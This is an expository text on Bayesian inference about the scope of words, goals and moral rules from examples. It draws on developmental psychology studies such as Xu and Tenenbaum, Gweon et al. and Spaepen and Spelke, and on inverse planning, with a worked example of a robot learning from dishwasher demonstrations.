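Learners may respond more when they see who chooses the examples than when they read about it. In a second paper from 2007, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*, Xu and Tenenbaum used computer-drawn objects that formed narrow groups within broader categories. In the teacher condition, the experimenter pointed to an object, called it a "fep", then pointed to two very similar objects and called them feps too. In the learner condition, she named only the first object and asked the child to point to two more, offering a sticker for getting both right. Children who wanted the sticker chose objects that closely resembled the first.

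Both groups had essentially the same three examples, but in the learner condition two of them came from someone who didn't know what the word meant. Children and adults in the teacher condition applied the word only to the narrow group, while those in the learner condition extended it to the broader category.

In the same calculation for mugs, "mugs" has a probability of 0.58 and "blue mugs" 0.35 after the demonstrator loads one blue mug. If the learner then picks up two more blue mugs and finds out only that they belong, these probabilities don't change. If the demonstrator picks those two mugs instead, the probability of "blue mugs" rises to 0.84, making it the more likely goal.

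The original study had only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times with adults, four times online and once in the laboratory. They measured the difference between the conditions as Cohen's *d*, which in the original study was 1.49 for adults (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 2.97) and 1.21 for children. In the five repetitions it was 0.17, 0.33, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.71. Only the last two, for which Lewis and Frank recruited 200 and 500 people, were statistically significant on their own. Pooling all seven results gave 0.53 (interval 0.28 to 0.78). The effect looks real but about a third as large as the original adult estimate.

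The effect grew steadily across the five experiments. Lewis and Frank added a picture of the teacher in the second experiment and used more uniform objects from the fourth onward, but they warn against attributing the increase to these changes, because the fifth experiment repeated the fourth exactly and still produced a noticeably larger effect.

Their exclusions may also have made the effect look smaller. To keep the examples the same in both conditions, they dropped anyone in the learner condition who clicked on an object outside the narrow group, which removed 63 people from the last experiment. If those people already suspected a broad meaning, dropping them made the two conditions look more alike.

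None of these experiments isolates strong sampling. An experimenter who points to three feps is choosing from the things the word applies to, but she is also trying to help, and learners might respond to the help and ignore the sampling. Someone washing her own dishes also chooses from the actions that fit her goal, but without meaning to teach anybody.

### Squeaky balls

In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) found that 15-month-olds pay attention to how someone obtains examples. An infant saw a box of blue and yellow balls through a clear window. The experimenter took out one or more blue balls and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers counted how often the infant squeezed it. Infants who think all the balls squeak should squeeze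 the yellow one more than infants who think only the blue ones do.

Let β be the share of blue balls in the box and *n* the number of blue balls that come out. If all the balls squeak, the chance of getting only blue ones is β<sup>n</sup>, whether the experimenter is picking squeaky balls or picking blindly. If only the blue balls squeak, the chance is 1 when she picks squeaky balls and β<sup>n</sup> when she picks blindly. With α as the infant's prior probability that she is picking squeaky balls, the evidence for "all the balls squeak" over "only the blue balls squeak" is

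$$L = \frac{\beta^{n}}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta^{n}}$$

A value of 1 means the balls favour neither hypothesis, and a value near 0 means they strongly favour "only the blue balls". The predictions below set α to 0 where the experimenter shook the balls out, 1 where the experimenter visibly searched for them, and 0.5 otherwise.

| Box | How the blue balls came out | Predicted *L* | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
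|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters blue | Three, by hand | 0.59 | 80% |
| Three-quarters yellow | Three, by hand | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repetition |
| Three-quarters yellow | Two, by hand | 0.12 | 47% |
| Three-quarters yellow | One, by hand | 0.40 | 82% |
| Three-quarters yellow | One, squeezed repeatedly | 0.40 | 82% |
| Three-quarters yellow | Three, shaken out | 1.00 | 76% |
| Three-quarters blue | Three, after a visible search | 0.42 | 73% |

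Three blue balls are an unlikely draw from a mostly yellow box, which suggests that the experimenter chose them for a reason. Most infants who saw this draw did not squeeze the yellow ball. When the same three balls fell out of a shaken box, the infants had no reason to think anyone had chosen them, and most squeezed the yellow ball. Seeing a single blue ball squeezed repeatedly did not discourage infants from squeezing the yellow one, which rules out the explanation that they simply got used to blue balls squeaking.

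Each group had only 15 to 17 infants, but the model's predictions correlated 0.97 with the average number of squeezes across the eight groups. A model restricted to weak sampling fails because it predicts no differences between the groups. One restricted to strong sampling does almost as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.92, so the experiments don't show whether infants work out how the experimenter is choosing or just expect people to choose selectively. Gweon and colleagues add that infants may have thought the experimenter was teaching them which balls squeak, since that would lead to similar predictions here.

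### Examples chosen to teach

A good teacher chooses examples that make her goal clear, rather than picking randomly from the cases it covers. If she wants the learner to wash all the mugs, she will avoid showing three blue ones, because they would suggest that only blue mugs need washing. When she does show three blue mugs, a learner who expects her to choose this way can infer more confidently that she wants only blue mugs washed than a learner who assumes she picked at random.

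Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe a model in which the teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other. In its simplest form, the teacher chooses a set of examples *X* in proportion to the probability that the learner would then give her goal, and the learner uses the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

$$p_{T}(X \mid h) = \frac{p_{L}(h \mid X)}{\sum_{X'} p_{L}(h \mid X')} \qquad\qquad p_{L}(h \mid X) \propto p_{T}(X \mid h)\,p(h)$$

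Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes ordinary strong sampling, calculate what a teacher would show that learner, update the learner to expect such a teacher, and repeat.

In the kitchen, a demonstrator who means "mugs" and picks at random will pick three blue ones 1 time in 27. A teacher who means "mugs" knows that seeing three blue mugs would lead an ordinary learner to give her goal a probability of only 0.16, whereas seeing three mugs that aren't all blue would raise it to 0.995. Under the first equation, she shows three blue mugs only about 1 time in 167. For a learner who knows she chooses this way, three blue mugs make "blue mugs" 33 times as probable as "mugs" with the priors included, compared with 5.4 times under random picking. A second round of the same reasoning raises this to about 180 times.

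What a teacher leaves out is also evidence. In experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues, which Lewis and Frank summarize, children saw someone demonstrate what a new toy could do. The children then discovered fewer of its other functions when a knowledgeable teacher gave the demonstration than when it looked accidental. A teacher who knew of more functions would presumably have shown them, so the children had less reason to look.

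Human teachers only partly fit this model. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) asked people to design necklaces that would teach someone a set of recurring patterns. The teaching model predicted their designs better than a model that only favoured simplicity, but people's necklaces were simpler than the teaching model's. Adding a penalty for complexity did not fully remove this difference. A learner that expects perfectly chosen examples may therefore read too much into what a real teacher leaves out.

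### Showing and doing

When demonstrating an action, a teacher can vary how she performs it as well as which objects she uses. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) developed a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration and tested it against people's behaviour in two experiments. As the model predicted, people systematically changed how they performed a task when they meant to teach it. These demonstrations also helped standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which estimate numerical scores for outcomes from someone's behaviour without accounting for whether that person is teaching.

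In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a demonstrator can use pauses, repetition and exaggeration to mark which parts of an act are essential and which are incidental. For this to work, the observer has to understand that she means to communicate. For example, if she holds a blue mug and a white one side by side before loading both into the dishwasher, an observer can infer that colour doesn't matter. An observer who thinks she is just doing the dishes will see only an odd delay before the mugs go in.

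Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, built both sides of this exchange into simulated robots that stack blocks. Suppose a red block and a green block start close together, with a blue one further away. The goal might be to have blue close to red, or to have all three close together. A robot trained only to reach its goals pushed the blue block to the red one in both cases, a result that satisfies both goals.

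The researchers trained a second teacher with an extra reward whenever it correctly inferred its own goal from its movements. For "blue close to red", this teacher instead moved the red block to the blue one, away from green. Across 500 situations in which two goals were easy to confuse, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary teacher. Some learners received the same kind of extra training. The table shows how often learners inferred the teacher's goal correctly.

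| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 75% |
| Ordinary | Extra training | 61% | 76% |
| Extra training | Ordinary | 50% | 80% |
| Extra training | Extra training | 69% | 85% |

The extra training helped most with fewer demonstrations, but that still meant 100 for each of 35 goals, and with fewer than that no learner mastered all the goals. Neither robot had a model of the other. The teacher checked its movements against its own inferences, which works only if the learner interprets movements in much the same way.

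People also need practice at teaching robots. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had 28 people teach a robot arm by moving it through tasks such as packing boxes and setting a table. To teach well, they had to divide each task into steps the robot could reuse, so "abstraction" here means how a task breaks down into parts rather than which objects it covers. Over four kinds of task, participants divided tasks better, recorded fewer redundant steps and took less time. They also watched an expert's video after each kind of task, so practice alone may not explain the improvement. Previous teaching experience was not significantly related to how well they divided the tasks.

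### Recordings from one room

Many robot demonstrations are recorded in whatever room is convenient, with the objects already there, so they are neither random draws nor carefully chosen lessons. Suppose a team records someone loading a mug 20 times in a test kitchen where every mug is blue. The intended goal is "mugs", and the robot will later work in homes where a third of the mugs are blue. If the robot treats the recordings as independent draws from the mugs in those homes, each one favours "blue mugs" by 3 to 1. After 20 recordings, the odds favour "blue mugs" by about 700 million to 1, even though the prior favoured "mugs".

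But the demonstrator had no other mugs to load, so the odds should stay at 5 to 1 in favour of "mugs". Further recordings there would only make the robot more confident in its mistake. European naturalists were in a similar position in the seventeenth century, as Navarro and colleagues point out. They had seen many swans, all white, but only in Europe, and the black ones were in Australia.

Doubting each recording separately gives little protection. With θ at only 0.02, the 20 recordings still favour "blue mugs" by about 1,900 to 1. The robot does better if it doubts the whole batch at once. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to the room having only blue mugs. Then, if the goal is "mugs", there is at least a 50% chance that all 20 recordings show blue ones. The batch can therefore at most double the odds for "blue mugs", and "mugs" stays ahead by 2.5 to 1. Even a 10% chance would limit the lead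 of "blue mugs" to 2 to 1.

A learner who assumes weak sampling treats a careful teacher's examples as accidental, which causes the opposite error. If the teacher shows three blue mugs because she wants only blue ones washed, the learner still gives a white mug a 0.9 chance of being something she wants washed. If she shows a white, a blue and a green mug because she wants all mugs washed, the learner gives a plate a 0.44 chance, although she deliberately showed no plates.

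In a single recording, some objects may go unused because the demonstrator left them out and others because they weren't available. Suppose the test kitchen had plates on the worktop but no white mugs. The demonstrator's not loading a plate is some evidence about her goal, because she could have loaded one, but her not loading a white mug isn't, because there were none. If the video shows only her hands and the rack, the learner may not be able to tell which objects were available.

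## How people judge the scope of an observed goal or rule

Someone who reaches for a toothbrush at a bathroom sink probably wants that particular one, but someone who does the same in a shop would be just as happy with any other brush of the same type. Spaepen and Spelke (2007) use this contrast in *Will any doll do?* to introduce a question about infants, who know little about sinks or shops. When a 12-month-old sees a person reach for a toy, does the infant think the person wants that particular toy, any toy of that narrow kind, or something broader?

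Infants can't answer questions, so the researchers used a method that Woodward published in 1998, which measures how long infants look at an event. Infants look longer at events they don't expect. An infant sits facing two toys on a stage while an actor reaches for the same toy again and again. Once the infant's looking time over three trials drops below half its total over the first three, the toys swap places. The actor then alternates between reaching for the same toy in its new place and reaching for the other toy, which is now in the old place. Infants who think the actor wants the first toy should look longer when she reaches for the other one.

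The researchers had four toys: a white male doll, a black female doll, a red tow truck and an orange dump truck. They ran six experiments.

| Infants | Toys at first | Toys at test | What infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A doll and a truck | The same two | The reach for the other toy |
| 16 | A doll and a truck | The other doll and the other truck | The reach for the other kind of toy |
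| 12 | Two identical toys, no actor | One of them and the other toy of that kind | The unfamiliar toy |
| 20 | Two different dolls or trucks | The same two | Neither reach |
| 16 | Two different dolls, always in view | The same two | Neither reach |
| 16 | Two different trucks, always in view | The same two | Neither reach |

When the researchers replaced both toys, infants who had seen the actor reach for the tow truck expected her to reach for the dump truck rather than a doll, and the effect was as strong as with the original toys. The experiment without an actor confirmed that infants could tell the two trucks apart, and the two dolls, but they didn't treat these differences as relevant to what the actor wanted.

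Infants watched the actor choose between two dolls about eight times on average, and she always reached for the same one. If she had wanted any doll and picked at random, the chance of her reaching for that doll eight times in a row would have been 1 in 256, so the size principle strongly favours the narrower goal. Yet the infants looked equally long whichever doll she reached for next. To test whether infants had lost track of the toys while a screen hid them, the researchers left the toys in view in the last two experiments and let the infants watch them move, but this made no difference.

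Spaepen and Spelke conclude that infants interpret a reach as aimed at a category at least as broad as the basic level. The experiments don't show how much broader, because a doll and a truck also belong to different broader categories, human figures and vehicles. An infant who has seen someone reach for a truck might accept a boat or even a chair as a substitute.

The evidence against narrower goals is weaker than the evidence for broad ones. It consists of three experiments, each with 20 infants or fewer, that found no difference. The actor also always reached to the same spot along the same path, so the infants may have learned little more from eight reaches than from one. Spaepen and Spelke suggest that infants might do better if the toy moved between reaches, or if the actor reached for several members of one narrow category. They expect adults to conclude that the actor wants one particular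 doll, but they did not test adults.

They also expect adults to adjust the level of abstraction to the available choices. If someone reaches for a dog instead of a chair and must then choose between a bird and a lamp, adults would probably widen the goal from dogs to animals and predict the bird.

Even infants seem to consider the rejected alternative when judging what an agent prefers. Luo and Baillargeon showed 5-month-olds an agent that repeatedly approached one object, either with a second object present or with the first object alone. When both objects were present at test, only the infants who had seen the agent pass over the second object looked longer when the agent approached it. Similarly, taking the only mug on a table reveals little about which mugs a person likes.

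### Copying the means or the end

Whether observers see an action as a means or as the goal also depends on the setting. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. Some infants saw the mouse end up in a toy house, and they usually just put it inside, without the hopping or the noises. The others saw no house and copied both the hopping and the noises. Carpenter and colleagues infer that infants treated the hopping as a means when the adult used it to achieve something else, and as the goal when there was nothing else to achieve.

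In a better-known study, Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked whether infants also consider why someone uses an odd method. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes how 14-month-olds watched an adult bend over and switch on a light panel with her forehead. In one condition, her hands rested on the table. In the other, she had wrapped a cloth around her upper body and hands, pretending to be cold. Infants tended to copy the head touch when her hands were free, and to use their own hands when hers were under the cloth.

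Gergely and colleagues explained this as reasoning about the adult's options. Someone who only wanted the light on would use her hands if they were free. If she uses her head anyway, the goal is probably "switch on the light with your head". When a cloth covers her hands, using her head is just the best way she has to switch on the light. Similarly, a learner who reasons this way and sees a demonstrator shut the dishwasher with her hip because she is carrying plates won't copy the use of the hip.

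Researchers have reproduced the difference in copying, but its cause is less clear. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports that 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the model's hands were free, and four of 14 when they were occupied. The sight of the wrapped-up adult may have distracted the infants from the head touch. To test this, the researchers let another group get used to the sight beforehand. Eleven of these 15 infants copied the head touch, even though the model's hands were occupied. If they had been reasoning about the model's options, they should still have used their hands.

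The researchers also added a distraction while the model's hands were free. Eight of 15 infants copied her, a rate between the two original results. The groups were too small to reliably distinguish this rate from either one, so the familiarization result is the stronger evidence for distraction.

Another explanation is that infants may find the action easier to copy from an adult in the posture they need themselves, since they have to put their hands on the table to lean forward and touch a lamp with their heads. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes an experiment that separated posture from having free hands. Infants copied most often when the adult's hands were on the table, whether they were empty or each held a ball, and less often when she held her empty hands in the air. The paper's own experiment also found no sign that infants reasoned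 about the adult's circumstances.

Bekkering, who worked on the original study, later proposed with Paulus, Hunnius and Vissers that infants copy an action when the model's posture resembles their own and the action has a noticeable effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that this group's results have other explanations too.

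*Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants* (2006), by Schwier, Van Maanen and colleagues, used a different task, in which the infants' own posture should matter little. An adult moved a toy animal to an endpoint in a particular way, and for some infants a barrier blocked the more direct route. Twelve-month-olds copied the adult's way of moving the toy more often when there was no barrier, so that she could have taken the direct route. However, the barrier could still have distracted infants from the movement, just as a toy house could distract them from a mouse's hopping.

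Infants therefore copy some means and leave out others, depending partly on the circumstances of the action. It's still unclear whether they choose by working out what the adult could have done instead, so a designer who wants a robot to reason that way can't assume that imitating infants would be a shortcut.

### Knowing a goal and helping with it

Looking longer at a surprising reach is also very different from doing what the person wants. *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age* (Hobbs and Spelke, 2015) compared the two. In the first experiment, 18 toddlers aged 14 months watched an actor repeatedly reach for a ball or a teddy bear. They looked longer when she then reached for the other toy, so they had registered her goal.

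Other children watched similar reaches. The toys then moved to the child's side of a platform, where the actor could neither see nor reach them. She looked puzzled, held out her hand and asked for help. She made four such requests of each child.

| Age | Number of children | Reaches before the first request | Times they gave the toy she had chosen | Times they gave the other toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
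| 14 months | 18 | 3 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 14 months | 18 | 6 to 12 | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 24 months | 18 | 3 | 2.78 | 1.56 |

The younger children were willing to help and gave her a toy in most trials, but they chose the right one at close to chance. Seeing more reaches didn't reliably improve their choices. The 24-month-olds gave the right toy more often, but not the first time she asked, when ten gave the right toy, seven gave the wrong one and one gave both.

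In the last experiment, the actor could see both toys and strained towards one of them while asking another 36 children aged 14 months for help. For half of the children, it was the toy she had chosen earlier, and for the other half, it was the one she had passed over. This time the children mostly gave her the toy she was straining towards. Her earlier choice made no measurable difference, so they seem to have relied only on what she was doing at that moment.

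Hobbs and Spelke consider several explanations. The younger children might not expect a person to keep wanting the same thing, they might not fully understand helping, or they might be unable to use what they know while planning their own action. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

If the first explanation is right, young children read goals broadly across objects but narrowly across time. At 12 months, they seem to take "she wants the tow truck" to cover trucks in general, but at 14 months they may take a goal to cover only the present moment. Hobbs and Spelke cite similar evidence from Sommerville and Crane, who found that infants used a person's earlier choices to interpret a new action in the same room, but not after everyone had moved to another room. When a demonstrator loads blue mugs and then leaves the kitchen, a household robot likewise has to judge whether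 she has a standing preference for them or was only doing that night's job.

The results also complicate any test of what a learner has understood. A learner can behave correctly with the wrong hypothesis, as in the kitchen with only blue mugs. These toddlers noticed what the actor wanted but did not act on it when they handed over toys, so a researcher who had seen only that behavior would have concluded that they had not noticed.

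### Rules against doing and rules against allowing

People also infer the scope of rules from examples, usually from seeing someone break them. Suppose a newcomer to a shared flat hears one flatmate tell off another for putting a wooden spoon in the dishwasher. The rule might be "don't put wooden spoons in", or it might be "don't let wooden spoons go through the wash", which would also require the newcomer to take out any wooden spoon someone else put in. Every violation of the narrower rule also violates the broader one, so the two hypotheses are nested.

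Adults' moral judgments often follow the narrower pattern. Cushman and Young (2011) summarize research finding that people judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, and harm caused as a means to a goal more harshly than the same harm caused as a foreseen side effect. Some theorists attribute such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that the size principle could explain how people learn narrow moral rules. May (2023) sets out the argument in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. Adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. A child who has heard only that she must keep her own promises has reason to doubt that the rule is to minimize promise-breaking by anyone. If it were, she would also expect to hear complaints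 about promises she had let others break. The same reasoning applies to side effects. The harms that people cause on purpose are a subset of those they foresee, so if adults complain only about the intended ones, the rule probably covers only those.

Suppose people in the flat leave other people's wooden spoons in the dishwasher about as often as they put spoons in themselves. Half of all violations of the broader rule would then be cases of leaving a spoon in. Each complaint about putting a spoon in therefore favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1, and four such complaints favour it by 16 to 1.

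After one complaint, however, 2 to 1 is a weak preference, and people seem to need only one complaint. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred a rule against causing an outcome, but not against allowing it, from a single violation in which someone caused it intentionally. The size principle could explain this if people think there are many more ways to allow an outcome than to cause it. For example, if four flatmates see each spoon and leave it there, one complaint about the person who put it there favours the narrower rule by 5 to 1. If people don't think allowing has many more ways, their preference for the narrower rule must come largely from the prior.

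Ayars and Nichols argue that people learn this prior. Most of the rules people encounter prohibit doing something, so people form the overhypothesis that rules generally do. In the first of three studies, participants learned either three rules against allowing an outcome or three rules against producing one. Those who learned rules against allowing were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In the last study, people who had seen laws that applied even to accidents were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

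These studies show that a few examples can shift the preference, but not how people acquired it, since an innate preference might shift just as easily. But the overhypothesis account explains why people would read the same single violation differently depending on which other rules they know, which the size principle alone can't explain.

The size principle also assumes that the complaints are a fair sample of the violations. It's easy to catch a flatmate putting a spoon in the dishwasher, but people usually miss it when a flatmate notices a spoon and does nothing, so they rarely complain about such omissions even when the rule covers them. A learner who doesn't allow for this will infer too narrow a rule. Recordings from a kitchen that has only blue mugs cause the same problem.

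May points out that many everyday rules do cover omissions, such as unwashed dishes, unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. People evidently learn these rules, so whatever makes them favour the narrower kind can't be very hard to overcome. A complaint about a single omission would rule out the narrower hypothesis.

### Whom a rule applies to

A rule can also apply to a narrow or broad set of people. In earlier experiments by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles, a made-up group, eat red berries and that Glerks, another made-up group, eat purple ones. Most children then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Some psychologists concluded that merely thinking about groups leads people to expect group-specific rules.

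Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether the statistics of the examples also matter. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In one condition, 20 were Glerks and 80 were Hibbles, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. A video picked out four ribbon-wearing Glerks in turn and labelled each "This is against the rule". The adults then judged whether other ribbon-wearers, including a Hibble and a visitor called a Zorg, were breaking the rule.

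If the rule applied to everyone, four violators picked at random would all be Glerks only about 1 time in 625. If Glerks made up 80% of the island, it would happen 41% of the time. For a group that makes up a share β of the population, and *n* violations that all come from it, a learner who starts with no preference between the two hypotheses should give the rule for everyone a probability of

$$p(\text{everyone} \mid n \text{ violations}) = \frac{\beta^{n}}{1+\beta^{n}}$$

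The table compares this model's predictions with how often adults applied the rule to the other group. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the prior odds in favour of "everyone" that the model would need to match the adults.

| Group's share of the island | Model without a preference | Adults | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
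| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |

Adults were more likely to restrict the rule to one group when that group was small, as the size principle predicts. The labels and the proportion wearing ribbons were the same throughout, so an automatic tendency to tie rules to groups can't explain the difference. But adults applied the rule to the other group far more often than the model predicts. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favour of inclusive rules, perhaps an overhypothesis that norms apply widely unless one learns otherwise.

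A prior can't be the whole explanation, because the adults' answers would require a different one in each condition. Group size affected their answers much less than the model predicts. They may have treated the four violations as weaker evidence than four independent random picks. Navarro and colleagues similarly found that people often discount additional examples. If the four violations together counted as only 0.6 of a violation, the formula would give 28%, 40% and 47% even with no preference for inclusive rules, which is very close to the adults' answers.

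Discounting doesn't explain everything either. In a fourth condition, where everyone on the island belonged to one group, the formula gives 50% however many violations there are, but adults applied the rule to the visitor 72% of the time. This suggests that people do favour inclusive rules, though the ratio is closer to 3 to 1 than to 240 to 1.

Adults were also more willing to apply the rule to the visitor than to the other group on the island. When Glerks were the minority, for example, the figures were 42% for the visitor and 28% for the other group. This is odd if the rule can cover only "Glerks" or "everyone", since both options treat the visitor and the other group alike. Perhaps people noticed that the video had passed over many ribbon-wearing Hibbles but no Zorgs, and inferred that Hibbles are allowed to wear ribbons.

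Partington and colleagues then ran the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. When the violators came from the small group, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 38% of the time, not significantly more than adults did. Five- and six-year-olds did so 66% of the time. The younger children's judgments were inclusive regardless of the group's size, but their answers when asked what the rule was showed some sensitivity to group size.

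These results may be compatible with those of Roberts and colleagues, because a statement such as "Hibbles eat red berries" names the group and suggests that it matters, whereas people have to interpret a violation. The rules studied were also about ribbons and hats on imaginary islands. Partington and colleagues caution that people may start with different priors for moral rules, and that the results may not hold in other cultures.

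People also infer a rule's scope from evidence other than examples of violations. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use agreement among others to infer whether a moral claim is true universally or only relative to some standard. Learners may also have to work out whether they have heard a rule at all. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* uses the example of "Don't dax!", which could be advice or a prohibition. The difference affects the scope of an instruction like "don't put knives in the dishwasher", which hardly applies to an already ruined knife if it's advice about keeping knives sharp, but may still apply if it's a house rule.

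### From words to goals and rules

A word learner, a helper and a newcomer to a flat all have to choose between nested hypotheses from a few examples, and they use some of the same evidence. Hobbs and Spelke describe a study by Ma and Xu in which someone took six dull objects from a jar. If the jar had held mostly interesting objects, 22-month-olds inferred that this person liked dull ones and later handed over another. If the jar had held only dull objects, they offered something more interesting. Sixteen-month-olds did not reliably make this distinction. The older children's inference relies on the fact that six dull objects would be an unlikely random draw from a mostly interesting jar, just as three Dalmatians would be an unlikely random set of examples if "fep" meant any dog.

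The closest equivalent of the Dalmatian task would be to show people someone who fetches one Dalmatian, or three different ones, and then ask which other toys that person would want. None of these experiments did this. The infants who watched eight reaches for one doll saw the same object each time, which is closer to the control in which children heard one pepper named three times. Their failure to narrow the goal is therefore weak evidence that goals work differently from words. The evidence that goals work the same way isn't strong either, since Spaepen and Spelke only predicted how adults would respond.

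Goals belong to particular people, whereas words are shared by everyone who speaks the language. A child who learns what "fep" means from one speaker can use it with others. But Buresh and Woodward found that infants who had learned what one person was reaching for did not expect a second person to want the same thing. Rules are more like words in this respect, and *The emergence of human prosociality* counts generality among the most important features of a social norm. So if one flatmate loads only blue mugs, a learner should be slow to expect this of the others. If she tells someone off for loading a wooden spoon, the learner has better reason to think that the rule applies to the whole flat.

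A learner therefore needs a separate prior for each dimension along which a goal or rule can generalize, rather than a single default level that makes it cautious or bold. Adults seem to read a rule narrowly when deciding which acts it forbids and more broadly when deciding who must follow it. Infants generalize a goal across trucks but perhaps not across rooms. Evidence about one dimension may be of little use for another.

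Unlike a word's meaning, a goal can also limit how many objects are wanted. If "fep" means any toothbrush, the word applies to every toothbrush, but a shopper whose goal is to buy a toothbrush wants only one, and any will do. A helper who infers the right category can still get the goal wrong by filling her basket with toothbrushes. This problem doesn't arise in the dishwasher example, because the owner wants every dirty mug washed, but it does when someone is making tea for one and needs only one of the twelve mugs.

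## Inferring a goal from the costs and structure of actions

Suppose the demonstrator is making tea. She walks past a red mug on the worktop and fetches a blue one from the far end of the kitchen. Under the size principle, one blue mug favours "blue mugs" over "mugs" by 3 to 1, wherever she found it. But someone who would be happy with any mug has little reason to walk that far, so the extra effort is also evidence about what she wants.

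Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that people tend to choose cheap ways of reaching their goals, though not always the cheapest. The learner scores each goal by how probable the observed actions would be for someone pursuing it, then combines the scores with its priors using Bayes' rule. For a single choice among several options, the probability that someone with goal *g* picks option *a* is

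$$p(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,c(a)}}{\sum_{a' \text{ achieving } g} e^{-\beta\,c(a')}}$$

Here *c*(*a*) is the cost of option *a*, such as distance or effort, and the sum runs over every option that would achieve the goal. Options that wouldn't achieve it get a probability of zero. The number β sets how consistently people choose lower-cost options. When β is zero, they pick at random among the options that would achieve the goal, and when it is high, they almost never choose a higher-cost one.

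If the red mug costs 2, the blue one costs 6 and β is 1, someone who wants any mug fetches the blue one with probability *e*<sup>−6</sup>/(*e*<sup>−2</sup> + *e*<sup>−6</sup>), or 0.018. Someone who wants a blue mug has only one option, so they fetch it with probability 1. The single trip therefore favours "a blue mug" over "any mug" by about 56 to 1. If the costs are swapped, someone who wants any mug fetches the blue one with probability 0.98, and the ratio is only 1.02. With the original kitchen priors, which favoured "any mug" by 5 to 1, "a blue mug" is ahead by 11 to 1 after the long walk, while "any mug" is still ahead by almost 5 to 1 after the short one.

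If every option costs the same, each one has a probability of 1/|*h*|, and the formula reduces to the size principle. Costs also mean that the learner doesn't have to decide which objects to count, because distant ones count for less. Suppose three blue mugs and a white one are by the sink, at a cost of 1 each, and the other eight mugs, one of them blue, are in a cupboard, at a cost of 4 each. Taking a blue mug from beside the sink then favours "a blue mug" over "any mug" by 1.44 to 1. The ratio would be 1.33 if only the mugs by the sink counted and 3 if all twelve counted equally.

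A third possibility is that she would accept any mug but prefers blue. If a blue mug is worth six units of effort more to her than a red one, she makes the long walk 88% of the time, so seeing one trip does little to distinguish this preference from a strict requirement. The difference matters when all the blue mugs are dirty, because a helper should bring her a red one if she only prefers blue. Inferring how much someone values a thing from the effort they spend to get it relies on assumptions that Liu and colleagues (2017), writing in *Science*, call a "naïve utility calculus".

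### Shortcuts not taken

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 people a dot, introduced as an alien, that moved across a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some versions. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

When the dot went around a solid wall, people rated goals A and B about equally likely, because that was the shortest route to either. When the wall had a gap leading straight towards B and the dot still went around, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The unused gap plays the same role as the red mug on the worktop.

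In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the dot's whole path and then judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with the average ratings.

| Model | Ratings during the movement | Ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
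| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model involves no reasoning about the whole route, yet it does almost as well as the best one. This is because on most trials the dot's latest step pointed to the same goal as its whole path. The trials with a gap are better evidence for inverse planning. At one point on those paths, the latest steps were equally consistent with A and B, but people still preferred the goal that the earlier route suggested.

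People also seem to allow for the possibility that a demonstrator changed her mind, which makes any detour weaker evidence of her goal. For example, she may have walked past the red mug on her way to get a biscuit and only then decided on tea.

The best-fitting β was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. As a rough illustration, the long walk would favour "a blue mug" by about 3,000 to 1 with the first value and about 8 to 1 with the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain part of the change, since people in the second experiment were told that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. So the same walk can be overwhelming or fairly modest evidence, depending on how consistent the learner thinks the demonstrator is.

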